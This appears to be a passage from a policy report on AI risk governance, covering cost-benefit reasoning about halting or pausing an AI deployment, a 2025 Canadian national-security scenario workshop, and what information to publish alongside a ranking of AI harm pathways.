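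Before halting a deployment, an official needs to estimate the harm and how much of it a halt would prevent. Suppose a system brings benefits of £50 million a year, and the top-ranked pathway has an expected harm of between £5 million and £500 million a year. Because other companies sell similar systems, halting this one would remove only 20% of the harm. A halt would therefore prevent between £1 million and £100 million of harm a year, so the official can't tell whether it would outweigh the lost benefits. It would do so only if the pathway's expected harm were above £250 million a year, and the ranking doesn't show whether it is. A company told to withdraw its product could also fairly ask how much its own system adds to the danger.

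A short pause may be justified even when a long halt is not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the expected harm is £500 million and a 90% chance that it is £5 million. A year's halt would prevent about £11 million of harm on average, at a cost of £50 million. A two-week pause would cost about £2 million. If testers could find out the true figure in that time, there would be a 10% chance of learning that a longer halt was worth nearly £50 million more than it cost, so the pause would be worth about £5 million on average. This holds only if testers can settle the question in two weeks, so an official who wants a pause should be able to say what they would look for.

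### How Canadian officials used scenarios

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what future AI might mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the exercise in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026.

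Participants received a background paper in advance. It combined five possible rates of AI progress, two degrees of human control and three patterns of competition into 30 scenarios, and the workshop considered five of them. In one, progress stalls. In another, AI is advanced but still short of human ability in some important respects. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in most or all cognitive tasks. Rivals control it in one, a single actor controls it in another, and nobody can control it in the third.

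The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments were neglecting them. They included two with controllable superintelligence, although they considered such control highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers were hoping for it. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a plan, but it limits what officials can conclude from the results. International cooperation is the main response in three of the five scenarios, but those are the three with superintelligence. A selection with fewer such scenarios would have made cooperation look less important.

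Different scenarios can also require opposite policies. If AI progress stalls, the proposed response includes promoting the use of AI. If progress continues quickly, countries risk falling behind by adopting AI too slowly, but adopting it too fast may create new weaknesses in critical systems. An official would need indicators of which scenario was unfolding before deciding how strongly to encourage adoption.

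The workshop's recommendations included better defences against cyberattacks and preparations for the possibility of superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary, and their executive summary mentions no budget, law or programme that changed as a result. Participants could speak freely because nobody would attribute their comments to them, but this also makes it harder to trace an idea from the workshop to a later decision. Future organisers could ask officials to write down, before and after the discussion, how they would divide a budget, then check a year later what their departments had funded.

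Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. In their February report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly write that a 5% chance of the worst loss of control should be enough to make it a priority. Both use the 5% as an illustration, not an estimate. Their argument is a strong one for planning, which takes little effort compared with the possible harm, but officials would need more than this to rank loss of control above another catastrophe or to halt a deployment.

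### What to publish with a ranking

Anyone who publishes a ranking should include enough information for readers to see when it applies and what could overturn it. For the official's five pathways, the accompanying note might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | Uses evidence available on 30 September 2026; next review in March 2027 or after a serious incident |
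| Horizon | Harm expected during 2027 |
| Definitions | Loss of control includes incidents during tests; one scale converts deaths and other harms into pounds |
| Spread of views | Four of eight panel members ranked the pathogen first, and four ranked it last |
| Omitted pathways | Military uses of AI, and gradual harms such as dependence on chatbots |
| What would change the order | The pathogen falls below fraudulent emails if its probability is less than about 1 in 33,000 a year |

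In this example, the pathogen's average rank is third, although nobody on the panel ranked it third. The official should publish both groups' reasons and avoid describing third place as a compromise. If the panel can't rank one of two pathways above the other, both pathways should get the same rank.

The last item should be specific enough to check. "New evidence about biological risks" is too vague, while a probability of 1 in 33,000 is precise but nobody can measure it directly. The official could add a result that would lead the panel to revise its estimate, such as a study in which novices with AI help completed a laboratory step they had previously failed. The Federation of American Scientists suggests also asking whether such evidence is likely to arrive in time to act. If the study would take three years and the decision is due in one, the official should say what the government will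 do in the meantime.

The note should list measures separately, with their costs and expected effects, so that readers don't assume the most harmful pathway should be funded first. It should also record changes between editions. Samwald and colleagues require developers to keep a dated changelog of how and why they updated their safety frameworks, and a ranking could have one too. If the pathogen moved from first place to third, readers could then check whether the panel had seen new evidence, changed a definition or replaced some of its members.
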